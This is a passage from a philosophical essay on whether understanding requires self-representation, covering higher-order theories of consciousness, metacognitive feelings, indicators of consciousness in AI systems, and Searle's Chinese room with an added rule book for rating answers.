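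The first network initially learned faster. After 50 to 100 rounds, the second had reduced its error by a larger proportion than the first, which was still at about 40% of its original error. The second network's advantage later shrank, and its smaller version eventually fell behind again. Cleeremans and colleagues conclude that once the hidden patterns were fairly stable, the second network could extract information from them that was unavailable to the first.

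This conclusion is reasonable if "available" means usable for another task, but the comparison does not show that the second network knew more about digits. The two networks had different tasks, so an error of 40% may mean something different in each. Five of the 35 values the second network had to produce were its own inputs. With only ten digits to tell apart, it could do well by learning which of ten patterns went with which state.

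In the other simulation, the second network bet on the first network's answers. The first network again learned to recognize digits, this time with seven inputs, like the segments of a digital watch, and 100 hidden units. The second network received the activity of those hidden units and had to bet high if the first network's answer was right and low if it was wrong. Psychologists had recently proposed wagering as a measure of awareness in people, reasoning that someone who consciously knows the reasons for a decision will bet more on it. Cleeremans and colleagues trained the second network at two speeds, which they labelled high and low awareness, and averaged the results of ten networks over 200 rounds.

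The second network's wagering got worse for the first 40 rounds, then improved. At the low point, the first network was right about half the time and the second network's bets were no better than chance. The second network mostly bet low before that point and mostly bet high afterwards. Cleeremans and colleagues suggest that round 40 may be when it stopped following the safe strategy and began learning to separate right answers from wrong ones.

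A second network that could not tell the first network's right answers from its wrong ones could produce the same curve. Suppose the first network is right with probability *p*, and the second always makes whichever bet is more often correct. The second will then bet well with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. This is 90% when the first network is guessing among ten digits, 50% when it is right half the time, and 90% when it is right nine times out of ten. If the bets had tracked individual errors, the rate would have stayed above 50% in the middle. The early decline also appeared when the second network learned a million times more slowly, which suggests that the decline came from the first network's improvement. The second network may have learned to detect particular errors later in training, but a rising average does not prove it. Proving it would require measuring metacognitive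 sensitivity, with the size of the bet as the confidence rating.

Cleeremans and colleagues claim only "a limited form of metarepresentation". They suggest that metarepresentations in people may also register whether one knows, hopes or fears something, while their second network registers only how hidden patterns relate to inputs and outputs. They add that a conscious system must have learned about its own representations over its development and must care what happens to it, and that no artificial system of the time met these conditions.

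A later project, *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025), removes the "self-model" from an artificial agent and predicts that its confidence judgments will get worse but its task performance will not. Such a result shows that confidence and competence can be separated in a machine. However, the researchers chose agents whose actions did not depend only on the self-model, so that performance would survive its removal, which makes the second half of the prediction fairly easy to satisfy.

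### Unconscious thoughts with full content

Even a perfect higher-order mechanism would not show that thinking depends on self-representation, and Rosenthal does not believe that it does. He argues that thoughts and desires have their intentional content whether or not they are conscious. On many theories, a thought has the content that it is raining partly because perceptions of rain tend to cause the thought and it interacts with a desire to stay dry. These connections can exist while the person is unaware of having the thought.

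Rosenthal draws the same conclusion about reasoning. A train of thought is rational because of how its contents are connected, so it can be rational without being conscious. People often think of the solution to a problem after they have stopped thinking about it, presumably because they kept working on it unconsciously. Rosenthal also cites work by Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues, who reported in 2006 that people made better choices about complex purchases when they had not deliberated consciously. Others have had difficulty replicating such results, but his argument requires only that unconscious thinking can be rational, not that it is better.

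The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued that a rational person needs beliefs and desires about their own beliefs and desires. First-order beliefs and desires may make an action rational, he thought, but they do not make it rational to change those beliefs and desires. Rosenthal replies that conflicting beliefs can affect each other directly. If a man believes that a shop is open and then sees that its lights are off, the new belief may displace the old one without any thought about either. Shoemaker could answer that fatigue or a blow to the head may also remove a belief, and that something must distinguish these changes from rational ones. But the difference may lie in how the beliefs' contents are related, as Rosenthal thinks, rather than in a further thought about them.

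Rosenthal's theory therefore does not make self-representation a condition of intentionality. If it did, a higher-order thought, which is unconscious but still about something, would need another thought about it in order to have content, and the regress would start again.

To get from the theory to a conclusion about understanding requires a second premise:

1. A thought is conscious only if the person represents herself as having it.
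2. Nobody understands a subject without having conscious thoughts about it.

Together these premises imply that understanding requires self-representation. Rosenthal accepts the first, but his view of thought gives him no reason to accept the second. John Searle comes closer to the second, since he holds that mental states presuppose consciousness and that an unconscious state can be about something only if it could in principle become conscious. Philosophers such as Terence Horgan and John Tienson also ground intentionality in conscious experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that theories that explain consciousness in terms of mental content have to reject Searle's thesis, because they would be circular if content already presupposed consciousness. People who accept one premise therefore have a strong reason to be wary of the other.

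These views can be combined by saying that mere thought can be unconscious but understanding, as a richer achievement, cannot. The example of the person who sees the bowling ball beside the peppercorn and feels that she now grasps the size of the Sun gives this some support, but the higher-order theory adds none.

An argument in the other direction, from self-representation to understanding, would need the much less plausible premise that consciousness is enough for understanding. A woman at a lecture in a language she doesn't know may consciously hear every word, and be well aware of hearing it, without understanding any of it.

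### Blindsight and the prefrontal cortex

Damage to the primary visual cortex can cause blindsight, in which people seem blind in part of their visual field but can still respond to things there. If researchers ask them to guess whether the blind area contains an X or an O, or whether a pattern of lines is horizontal or vertical, they are remarkably accurate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can also reach for objects there with at least 80% of normal accuracy, and even catch a ball, while denying that they see anything.

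Higher-order theorists have a simple explanation of blindsight. Closer to Truth's *Lau's Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory* quotes Lau's view that in blindsight a first-order representation occurs without the corresponding higher-order one. Opponents of higher-order theories can explain blindsight too. Fred Dretske thought that the states involved are too coarse to count as perceptions, and Robert Kirk thought that they guide movement but are not available to belief. Others have suggested that it feels like something to be in these states, although the person has no access to them.

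Blindsight challenges the idea that unconscious states can do everything conscious ones can. Lawrence Weiskrantz, a psychologist who studied it for decades, observed that patients do not use what they see unconsciously in flexible thinking. They can guess "X" when asked but do not reason from it, and the ability to use and connect information is a large part of understanding. Rosenthal accepts the observation but reverses the explanation. He argues that flexible thinking about a perception very likely brings higher-order thoughts with it, so whatever blocks one is likely to block the other. The benefit to understanding may come entirely from the flexible thinking rather than the higher-order thoughts.

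An experiment with word stems raises a similar problem. Larry Jacoby and colleagues showed people a word such as "reason", followed by the stem "rea–", and told them to complete the stem with any other word. People mostly succeeded if they had seen the word consciously. If it appeared too briefly for that, they tended to write the word they were supposed to avoid. Rosenthal replies that the instruction was to avoid a word they had seen, and they thought they hadn't seen one. This seems right, and it means that self-representation does matter for some tasks. People who have to act on what they have seen, and not just on what is there, need information about their own seeing.

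Studies of blindsight cannot isolate higher-order processing, because the brain damage that causes it also impairs ordinary vision. In 2006, Lau and Richard Passingham looked for a similar effect in people with normal sight. They used masking, in which a second image interferes with the first, and found two conditions in which participants identified shapes equally well but reported seeing them more often in one. The condition with more reported seeing also involved more activity in part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Rosenthal suggests that this activity might be the higher-order thoughts he posits, but it might instead reflect deciding what to report. Michel adds that the size of a fold in the prefrontal cortex correlates with how well people do on tests of reality monitoring, though these tests don't necessarily measure consciousness.

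More recent studies have mostly tested other theories. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in 2025, compared predictions registered in advance. According to workspace theory, a state is conscious when its information is available throughout the brain, and the prefrontal cortex plays a necessary role. Integrated information theory places conscious content mainly at the back of the brain. The results partly contradicted both theories. Prefrontal activity carried only some of the details of what participants saw, and the expected burst of activity when an image disappeared was generally missing.

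This matters less for higher-order theories than it may seem, because a prefrontal state that represented someone as seeing a face would not need to contain every detail of the face. On Lau's theory, it might contain little more than a pointer. *Brain Representation in Conscious and Unconscious Vision*, also from 2025, found that frontal and parietal areas represent unconscious content too, so finding a face represented in the prefrontal cortex does not show that the person is conscious of it. For a higher-order theory, the relevant evidence would be a representation of the person seeing the face, which is hard to distinguish from a representation of the face itself.

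*Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a July 2026 review of evidence from electrodes inside the human brain, found the results broadly consistent with locating perceptual consciousness in sensory areas beyond the primary ones. This counts against Rosenthal's view that higher-order awareness would almost certainly occur in the prefrontal cortex, although a higher-order theory could place that awareness elsewhere.

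Experiments on monkeys and mice may help, because researchers can interfere directly with the prefrontal cortex. The *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2026) includes a test of whether consciousness requires this region. The test measures how well the content of a perception can still be read from activity in the parietal cortex. On a higher-order theory, first-order content could survive there after the animal had stopped being conscious of it, as it does in blindsight. A successful reading would therefore not refute the theory.

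### Empty thoughts and thoughts about rocks

Ned Block argued in 2011 that higher-order theories fail because a thought can mistakenly represent a mental state that does not exist. Suppose someone has the higher-order thought that she is seeing red, but she is not in any visual state. According to Rosenthal, what an experience is like depends on how the higher-order thought represents it, so it should be for her just as if she were seeing red. But on his theory the conscious state is the one the thought is about, and here there is no such state. The thought itself isn't conscious either, unless she has a third-order thought about it, so she seems to have a conscious experience without being in any conscious state.

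Rosenthal replies that higher-order theories do not predict that empty thoughts ever occur, and that a theorist could stipulate that they don't. He also thinks that people's awareness of their own states is sometimes mistaken. In change blindness, for example, people fail to notice an obvious change in a scene. They remain aware of the object as it was before, although there is evidence that their visual system has registered the change. He treats an empty higher-order thought as an extreme case of the same thing. In his view, consciousness is a matter of how a person's mental life appears to her, and that appearance can be false.

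The stipulation does not help much, because Block wants to know what the theory implies about a case that seems possible. The appeal to appearances is better, but it makes the first-order state unnecessary for the experience. That departs greatly from the original idea that some of our mental states are conscious because we are aware of them. Farrell, in *Higher-order theories of consciousness and what-it-is-like-ness*, concludes that theories of this kind fail if they are meant to explain what experience is like, though others have disputed his argument.

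Rosenthal's reply counts against the claim that self-representation guarantees understanding, whatever it implies about consciousness. If a person can be aware of a perception she doesn't have, she can presumably also be aware of grasping a proof that she doesn't grasp. She would have a genuine higher-order thought about her own mind, but it would be wrong.

In 1993, Alvin Goldman raised a simpler objection. Thinking about a rock doesn't make the rock conscious, so why should thinking about a mental state make the state conscious? The usual reply is that the theory applies only to mental states, because the transitivity principle concerns awareness of being in a state, such as pain or belief, and a rock isn't a state a person can be in.

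This deals with the case of the rock but not with the case of posture. Sitting is a state a person is in, and she can be aware of it without inference, but it is not a conscious state. The higher-order theorist has to add that the state must be mental, and Goldman can then ask why being mental makes the difference. One answer is that becoming conscious does not change a state in itself, any more than becoming famous changes a person's height. "Conscious" is just the word for mental states we are aware of. If that is right, the objection loses its force, but anyone who thinks conscious pain has a special inner quality will feel that the answer leaves that quality out.

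It matters for understanding that the state must already be mental before the higher-order thought occurs. A thought about a belief does not give the belief its content, just as a thought about a rock does not give the rock any.

### Indicators for artificial systems

Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, turned several scientific theories of consciousness into lists of features that researchers could look for in AI systems. They assumed, as a working hypothesis, that performing the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. Besides higher-order theories, they drew on workspace theory and others. The four higher-order indicators follow Lau's version closely:

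| Indicator | What the system must have | Its place in Lau's theory |
|---|---|---|
| HOT-1 | Perception that is noisy or partly generated from within | Creates the need for a monitor |
| HOT-2 | Monitoring that separates reliable perceptual representations from noise | The discriminator |
| HOT-3 | A general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions, with a strong tendency to update beliefs according to the monitor | The stubborn disposition to believe |
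| HOT-4 | Sparse and smooth coding of perceptual qualities | The space in which red is closer to pink than to green |

*Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), a later version of the method, uses such indicators to inform credences, or degrees of confidence that a particular system is conscious. No single indicator is meant as proof. A system could have HOT-2 simply by filtering noise from a camera, and nobody would conclude from this that it understood the scene. HOT-3 is more relevant to understanding because it requires beliefs that the system can use in many ways. But this requirement is the first-order part of HOT-3, and a system could have such beliefs without monitoring them.

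*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested HOT-3. To examine the monitoring part, the researchers gave language models examples labelled by which internal belief was dominant, then asked them to predict the label in new cases. The models often did well above chance, but the paper says explicitly that it was not assessing consciousness. Other experiments insert a concept into a model's internal activity and test whether the model notices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) allows that such results might be evidence of access consciousness, meaning that information is available for reasoning, speech and action, but says that they do not bear directly on whether the model has experiences.

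It is also unclear how much an indicator should raise anyone's confidence. *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, a commentary on the method, puts the problem in terms of odds:

odds of consciousness given the indicator = prior odds × (probability of the indicator if conscious ÷ probability of the indicator if not conscious)

The ratio in brackets measures the strength of any sign, including signs of understanding. Someone who starts at 10% confidence should go up to 50% if the ratio is 9, but only to about 14% if it is 1.5. To find the correct ratio, researchers would need a set of artificial systems that they already knew to be conscious or not, and they have no such set.

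Understanding is easier to check, at least in part. Researchers can test how well a system explains a subject and applies it to unfamiliar cases, and compare the results with how well it monitors itself. People who think understanding requires experience will not consider these tests sufficient, but most others will accept them as some evidence.

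## The view that self-evaluation needs no concept of a mind

The French philosopher Joëlle Proust holds that a thinker can evaluate its own remembering, perceiving and reasoning without representing any of its states as a memory, a perception or a belief. *Metacognitive Feelings* (Fernández Velasco and Loev, 2024) quotes a passage from *The Great Gatsby* in which the narrator almost remembers some words he heard long ago. He has the concept of memory, so he can describe what happened as a failure to remember. According to Proust, he did not need that concept to have the feeling of almost remembering, or for the feeling to keep him searching.

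This goes against an older tradition in psychology. As Proust (2025) recounts in *Metacognition*, John Flavell and Henry Wellman argued in 1975 that people monitor themselves by applying what they know about people in general. Young children seemed to fit this view, since they claimed skills they didn't have and expected to solve problems they then failed. Proust builds instead on a model from *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, in which a system repeatedly compares its current state with its goal and acts to reduce any difference until none remains. Someone searching her memory for a name can go through this cycle by comparing each candidate with the cues she has until one fits, and she needn't think of the candidates as memories to do so.

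### What separates metacognition from metarepresentation

Proust argues that metacognition and metarepresentation each have properties that the other lacks. One property of metacognition is causal contiguity, which means that the evaluation and the process it evaluates affect each other in a single loop. A slow search for a name makes the searcher doubtful, and the doubt may end the search. A metarepresentation, such as a thought about John's belief that it will rain, needs no such link. John may be abroad, and the thought will not change what he believes.

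Metacognition also has epistemic transparency, which roughly means that whoever evaluates a piece of information can also use it. A woman who feels sure of "Canberra" can immediately book a flight there. By contrast, people can metarepresent things they neither accept nor understand, as when a student writes down that her physics teacher believes space is curved.

The third property is procedural reflexivity. A feeling of doubt concerns the thinker's own search simply because that search produced it, so the thinker need not identify whose search it is. A metarepresentation must specify whose state it is about, and a person can get this wrong. A teacher who finds an old, unsigned exam paper may judge that its author confused Canberra with Sydney, without realizing that she wrote it herself.

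Metarepresentation allows recursion without a fixed limit. Ann can suspect that Ben thinks that Carol doubts the forecast, but people don't seem to have feelings of knowing about their feelings of knowing. Metarepresentations can also combine with any other belief in reasoning, which philosophers call inferential promiscuity. A man who judges that he believes the answer is Canberra only because his brother told him, and who remembers that his brother likes to tease, can conclude that he should look it up. He can also wonder whether his brother has misled other people. A bare feeling of confidence may lead him to answer or hold back, but it can't serve as a premise.

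Proust concludes that the two capacities have different functions, although people can redescribe a feeling in words, such as "I feel that I know this". The list best supports her conclusion when the metarepresentation is a sentence-like thought about someone else. Rosenthal's higher-order thoughts are about the thinker's own current states, which may well cause those thoughts, so causal contiguity does not rule out every kind of metarepresentation. Feelings lack recursion and free inference, which shows that they are not full propositional thoughts. They might still represent mental states in a cruder format, much as a gauge represents a fuel level without using a sentence.

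Better evidence comes from cases where the two capacities give different results. In *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, Proust (2019) describes an experiment she ran with Markus Paulus and Beate Sodian on children of about three and a half. The children learned pairs of animals and objects, then saw an animal and picked its partner from four options. Afterwards they rated their confidence on a scale of five smiley faces. Their ratings were no higher for pairs they had remembered than for pairs they hadn't, but they looked longer at the confident faces when they had answered correctly. Part of this difference between gaze and ratings may come from the difficulty of using a rating scale at that age, but three-year-olds can also choose sensibly which questions to skip, whether or not they pass false-belief tests.

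### Where metacognitive feelings come from

Early theories of metacognitive feelings assumed that a mechanism has direct access to mental states and produces matching feelings, such as a feeling of error when it detects an error. Fernández Velasco and Loev report that researchers largely abandoned this view in the 1990s, partly because people often turned out to be making up their reports about their own minds.

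The theories that replaced it hold that the feelings arise from cues. On the British quiz show *University Challenge*, contestants often press the buzzer before the host has finished the question and before they have found the answer. They rely on a feeling of knowing, which depends partly on cues distinct from the answer itself, such as how familiar the question's words are and how much related information comes to mind. A contestant who hears "capital of Australia" may feel that she knows it because the topic is familiar and she recalls several facts about Sydney. Similar cues help to produce the tip-of-the-tongue experience, in which a word stays out of reach. Familiarity in turn depends on fluency, the ease with which someone processes a thing, so a face or word can seem familiar merely because it is large and clear.

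Koriat calls these cues "vehicle information". A vehicle is whatever carries a content, as ink carries a sentence, and a printer can tell whether the ink is dry without reading the page. According to Proust, the useful cues in a memory search include how many alternatives the question brings up, how long the search takes to start and how long it lasts. People are aware only of the resulting feeling, not of weighing the cues, and that feeling influences whether they answer, keep searching or give up.

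The feelings are useful because experience corrects them. Proust describes a model of learning in which the brain compares its present confidence with a running average of past outcomes at similar levels of confidence. Cues that went with success gain influence. A child could learn this way that slow searches usually fail, without ever thinking that her memory is poor.

*How does metacognition work?* (2016) also offers reasons why these evaluations should be feelings. One is that feelings vary in strength and pleasantness, which suits decisions about how much effort to make. Another is that conscious feelings supply a "common currency" for comparing different actions, such as searching a little longer or asking someone else. The post acknowledges that a full argument for consciousness would need much more. Comparing actions this way requires valuing them on one scale, but a machine could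 do that without feeling anything.

An experiment by Nussinson and Koriat shows how independent the feelings can be of what a person believes. Participants judged how hard anagrams would be for other people. They rated an anagram as easier if they had seen its solution, because it then seemed easy to them. When the experimenters explained the mistake, the participants corrected their ratings, but under time pressure they made the same mistake again. They still had the feeling after learning that it was misleading, and it guided their ratings when they had no time to overrule it.

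Cues can also come from the body. Fernández Velasco and Loev describe a recognition test in which the seat vibrated, too weakly for participants to notice, just as some of the items appeared. The vibration made participants more likely to say they had seen an item before, whether or not they had. Apparently they took slight bodily arousal as a sign of remembering.

Fernández Velasco and Loev try to explain all this within predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its input and revises its predictions when they turn out wrong. The difference between prediction and input is the prediction error. On their account, changes in the body's internal organs serve as cues to how the error in a mental task is likely to develop, and a metacognitive feeling is pleasant to the extent that the brain expects the error to fall quickly. If *E* is the error and *t* is time:

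pleasantness ≈ expected rate at which *E* falls = expected −d*E*/d*t*

Suppose one task has an error of 10 that the brain expects to fall by 4 in the next second, and another has an error of 2 that it expects to fall by 1. The first task should feel better, even though its error will still be larger a second later. On this view, a word on the tip of the tongue feels bad when the search stops making progress. The feeling can also lead the person to, for example, search differently or shift attention.

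The account has the advantage of covering feelings, bodily effects and mental action with one mechanism. But it is a proposal designed to fit existing findings, and cue-based theories explain many of the same findings more simply. The account does not require the concept of a mind either. When Fernández Velasco and Loev write that feelings "model the agent's situation", they mean a forecast of error, not a theory of what beliefs and memories are.

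### Carruthers and Williams on model-free metacognition

Carruthers had long explained animals' apparent self-monitoring without metacognition, but in a 2022 article with the psychologist David Williams he accepted a limited form of it. They distinguish model-based metacognition, which uses at least a simplified model of one's own mind, from model-free metacognition, which represents some mental state or process in oneself without such a model. A student who writes down a name because she knows she forgets names more easily than faces is using model-based metacognition. Carruthers and Williams think that human judgments of confidence and knowing are also model-based, and they cite evidence that these judgments share no resources with those used in the behavioral tests that researchers give animals. They conclude that the tests do not show that animals have even a simplified model of the mind.

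The model-free metacognition that Carruthers and Williams describe resembles Proust's procedural metacognition, but it must represent the mental state or process itself. Proust requires only signals that reflect how a process is going and help to control it. Carruthers and Williams find two plausible examples of the model-free kind.

Carruthers and Williams think that emotions such as curiosity and interest, and the signals that accompany a failed memory search, include a representation with the content *unknown*. A cat sniffing at a closed box, for example, seems to register that something about the box is missing from what it has learned so far. In 2018 Carruthers had argued that an animal cannot want knowledge without a concept of knowledge. The new proposal removes this difficulty because the cat can mark the contents of the box as unknown without having that concept.

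It's debatable how much this tells the cat about itself. "Unknown" means unknown to somebody, and a person who uses the word usually understands that others may know what is in the box. For the cat, the label might work only as an instruction to look inside. That would explain the cat's curiosity just as well, but the label would then be about the box rather than the cat's ignorance.

The second example is mental effort. Multiplying 37 by 24 in one's head is more tiring than counting to twenty, and many animals also have to decide how much attention to give a task. Carruthers and Williams argue that such decisions depend on a signal that rises and falls with the use of executive resources, which are the limited capacities for directing attention and holding things in mind. The signal works like a gauge in a car, except that it measures something mental. This example is stronger than the first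 because the resources belong to the animal and not to the box. In a 2021 paper of his own, Carruthers also judged effort appraisal the most plausible instance of this kind of metacognition. However, a correct calculation and a hopelessly wrong one can take the same effort, so the signal doesn't show whether the calculation is going right.

### Ease of processing and grasp of content

Procedural metacognition tracks how processing is going, and for some subjects this is a fair guide to understanding. A student who has worked through many proofs will usually follow a new step more easily if she grasps the idea behind it. Connections between contents also affect processing. In one experiment that Fernández Velasco and Loev describe, participants read groups of three words, some coherent, such as "salt", "deep" and "foam", which all suggest the sea, and others unrelated, such as "dream", "ball"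 and "book". The coherent groups produced more activity in the muscle used for smiling and less in the one used for frowning. Since seeing connections is a large part of understanding, a feeling that responds to them is some evidence of understanding.

Fluency has other causes, however. People tend to judge a statement more likely to be true if it is easier to read, though clear print can make a false statement easy to read. Proust notes that people who reason in a hurry overlook relevant aspects of a problem, and that their answers then seem correct because they came easily. She also cites evidence that people's confidence about what they see reflects how consistently they would make the same choice, but a person can consistently repeat a misunderstanding.

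Experience may also correct feelings of understanding less well than feelings of knowing. A contestant who presses the buzzer finds out within seconds whether she knew the answer. Someone who misunderstands a theory may go for years without meeting a question that exposes the mistake, so people often lack the feedback that makes such feelings reliable. Studies of how well readers judge their own comprehension can help show how serious this problem is.

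In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, Shea gives such feelings a larger role. He argues that a reasoner must appreciate that the conclusion follows, not just have one thought cause another. This appreciation can't easily be a further belief that the premises support the conclusion. As Lewis Carroll pointed out in 1895, the reasoner would then need another belief to get from that belief and the premises to the conclusion, and so on without end. Shea proposes that the appreciation is an epistemic feeling, a form of procedural metacognition. If he is right, some self-evaluation is part of following an argument and not just a sign that someone has followed it.

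An argument can feel right without being good. "All national capitals have government offices, and Canberra has government offices, so Canberra is a national capital" may seem fine to a quick reader because every statement in it is true. But Sydney also has government offices, so the same reasoning would prove that Sydney is a national capital, which it is not. A person who understands the argument can see this problem, but her feeling that the original wording is right does not show that she can.

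### The objection from ordinary control

Keeping one's balance also involves prediction, feedback and correction. The philosopher Jennifer Nagel raised this case in 2014 to suggest that Proust's view makes metacognition far too common. In *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, Langland-Hassan adds the examples of swatting flies and jumping rope, movements the brain controls by comparing predictions with results. Carruthers would classify much of what Proust calls metacognition as executive control, which includes directing attention and resolving conflicts between processes.

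Proust replies that there are different levels of control. Metacognition assesses the informational quality of activities such as remembering, categorizing and solving problems, while balance has no informational goal. Metacognitive feelings are also conscious, unlike the automatic processes that keep the body stable. The point about goals is stronger than the point about consciousness, because dizziness is a conscious feeling that helps people keep their balance, and nobody counts it as metacognition. But even together, the two criteria are broad. Someone who squints at a blurred road sign has an informational goal and a conscious sense that she is seeing badly. Proust can call this metacognition, but it hardly shows that the person is thinking about her own mind.

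The psychologist Josef Perner further objects that a creature might register only that a task is difficult. "This question is hard" would then be like "this room is hot", which depends on the speaker's state but is not about it. Langland-Hassan finds no direct reply to this in Proust's work. Proust does answer a related objection, that procedural metacognition only monitors the task, by drawing on a model with two accumulators. One gathers evidence for each option until it reaches a threshold and triggers a choice. The other adjusts that threshold in light of earlier successes and failures. The information used to choose between two options therefore differs from the information used to measure uncertainty. Fernández Velasco and Loev mention some support for separating the two, since experimenters can change people's confidence without changing their accuracy.

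Langland-Hassan accepts the distinction but doubts that it answers Perner's objection, because the second accumulator could be measuring the difficulty of the question rather than the thinker's confidence. He also criticizes Proust's claim that the feelings represent neural properties of the vehicle. If the model is computational, it could run on something other than neurons, and the second accumulator would have no neural properties to represent. This criticism seems less damaging. Any process that takes time has a speed and a duration, so Proust could drop the word "neural" and keep the rest of the claim.

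Langland-Hassan suggests that difficulty matters because people can learn to draw conclusions about themselves from it. The philosopher Gareth Evans observed that someone who wants to know whether she believes something can usually just consider whether it is true. Langland-Hassan adds a rule for ignorance: if a question is very difficult, believe that you do not know the answer. Proust regards such rules as shallow and purely verbal, and Langland-Hassan asks in reply whether self-awareness gets much deeper. Either way, only a thinker with the concept of knowledge can form the belief that the rule requires. A creature without that concept could find the question just as hard, and give up just as sensibly, without concluding anything about itself.

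## The view that self-representation is neither necessary nor sufficient

If a creature can sensibly give up on a hard question without any concept of knowledge, understanding may not depend on representing one's own states. Philosophers who take this view deny that self-representation is either necessary or sufficient for understanding. The two denials need separate arguments, and the philosophers who supply them often disagree with each other. John Searle, who gave the best-known argument against sufficiency, believes that no program understands anything merely by running, whereas many who reject necessity identify understanding with abilities that a program might have.

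### The Chinese room with a second rule book

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined himself locked alone in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, and the characters look to him like meaningless squiggles. People outside pass in two more batches, along with rules in English for matching symbols by shape and handing some back. They call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and the symbols he returns answers. In one example, the story is about a customer who gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. When asked whether the customer ate it, Searle follows the rules and returns the symbols for "No".

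Searle's target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale, which answered questions about restaurant stories using stored information about restaurants. Searle imagines following rules for answering questions in Chinese that are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He answers questions in English equally well, but he understands only the English ones. Since he can run the program without understanding Chinese, he concludes that running a program is not sufficient for understanding.

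The man in the room could also have a second rule book, for rating his answers. Before he hands out an answer, he counts how many lines of the script support it and how many support the closest alternative. If nine lines support "No" and one supports "Yes", he adds one symbol. If the count is five to four, he adds a different one. Readers outside take these symbols to mean "I'm sure" and "I may have misread the story". The room now does roughly what the speaker does when they name Canberra as the capital and admit they may be confusing it with Sydney.

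Searle would say that a program doesn't gain understanding by rating its own answers. He considered a similar addition when critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera and moving limbs. He replied that if he did the computer's job, the camera's signals would reach him as more Chinese symbols, and he wouldn't know that they came from a camera. The ratings would also just be symbols that he produces by following rules. His argument doesn't depend on the program being simple, since he says he could have "any formal program you like" and still understand nothing.

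The man does learn something from the rating book, because he can read English. If its introduction explains that a wide margin usually goes with a correct answer, he will believe that a slip with a wide margin is probably right. This is a genuine belief about a representation, but he still has no idea whether the slip is about hamburgers or hats. So even people who reject Searle's view of programs should accept that someone can assess a representation accurately without understanding it.

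A defender of sufficiency could answer that the man's metarepresentation is incomplete, because he is thinking about the slip but not about what it means. A complete one would be the thought that this slip means the customer did not eat the hamburger. But to think that, he would normally have to understand the slip already, so the metarepresentation could hardly be the source of his understanding. Even a complete metarepresentation does not guarantee much understanding, as Proust's example of the physics student shows.

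### Whether the whole room understands

The most common objection to Searle, the systems reply, is that the man is only one component, like a computer's central processor, and that the whole system of man, rules, scratch paper and stored symbols understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and do all the calculations in his head. He would then contain the whole system, but he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means.

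This answer assumes that if something in a person's head understands Chinese, the person does too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports several reasons to doubt this. Jack Copeland points out that parts of the brain solve equations that let people catch cricket balls, though most of those people couldn't solve the equations themselves. David Cole and Ned Block compare the man who has memorized the rules to a case of multiple personality. Cole also imagines people asking, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" and getting answers that don't describe Searle. He concludes that if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone else, whose beliefs come from the program and its database.

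The rating book slightly strengthens this conclusion. If people ask in Chinese how sure the speaker is that the customer left the hamburger, the reply reflects how well the story supports that answer. If they ask Searle in English, he will say he didn't know there was a hamburger. So the ratings, like the answers about breakfast, belong to the Chinese speaker if they belong to anyone.

Self-monitoring also helps answer Searle's complaint that the systems reply would make his stomach a subsystem that understands, because a stomach also processes information under some description. A system that grades its answers and withholds the bad ones differs from a stomach in a way that seems relevant. But Searle can reply that the symbols are answers, good or bad, only to the people outside. The rating book gives those people more to interpret, but it does not show that the symbols mean anything to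 the system, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Daniel Dennett thinks Searle's conclusion seems obvious only because people picture too simple a program. In *Living on the Edge* (1993), he repeats a passage from *Consciousness Explained* (1991) about a program whose conversation seems to show that it gets a joke. Dennett argues that if readers have no idea whether such a complex system would really understand the joke, they have already conceded that Searle's example works by making people imagine a simpler case. He adds in the 1991 book that the program would need extensive knowledge about its own responses. If so, something like the rating book was in Searle's room from the start, because a program that could never say how it knew something, or admit a mistake, would not pass for a native speaker.

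Searle, imagining himself in the Chinese room, concludes that he doesn't understand Chinese partly because this seems obvious to him. Larry Hauser objects that people usually, but not necessarily always, know when they understand a language. This objection matters to anyone who denies that understanding requires self-representation, because it allows that the man in the room understands Chinese without realizing it. Dennett similarly charges that Searle confuses the claim that symbol manipulation can't produce meaning with the claim that it can't produce awareness of meaning. In an exchange with Dennett in The New York Review of Books, Searle replied that the man doesn't understand Chinese at all, consciously or unconsciously.

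Searle can support this reply without relying on introspection. The man cannot produce the Chinese word for a hamburger when shown one, or pick out a hamburger when shown the word. These failures are better evidence than the man's own opinion of whether he understands. They also suggest that he lacks a connection between the symbols and hamburgers, rather than a view of his own states.

### Where content comes from

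Many philosophers think that causal links to the world give mental states their content. Jerry Fodor accepted in 1980 that running a program is not enough for having beliefs, but thought that a computer with the right causal links could have them. In his view, Searle had shown only that a man shuffling symbols inside a robot is the wrong kind of link, but had concluded that no link would work. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right links were, and Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan each tried to identify them.

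Dretske started from the idea that one thing can carry information about another, as smoke does about fire, whether or not anybody notices. Carrying information is not enough for belief, because a belief can be false and information, in Dretske's sense, cannot. He therefore added that a state represents something if its function is to indicate that thing, and that it misrepresents when it fails in that function. A fuel gauge has its function because people designed it, but the inner states of animals get theirs from natural selection and learning, without a designer or interpreter.

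Millikan looked at how other systems use a representation. When a honeybee returns from a patch of flowers, the angle of its dance corresponds to the direction of the nectar, and bees that watch the dance fly that way. On her account, the dance is about the nectar's location because this correspondence explains how earlier dances helped bees find food. A dance is incorrect if its angle doesn't match the nectar's direction, even though no bee needs the idea of a mistake. Davidson would say that the bees are not judging anything. That may be true, but the example shows how something can be incorrect by a standard that doesn't come from an observer.

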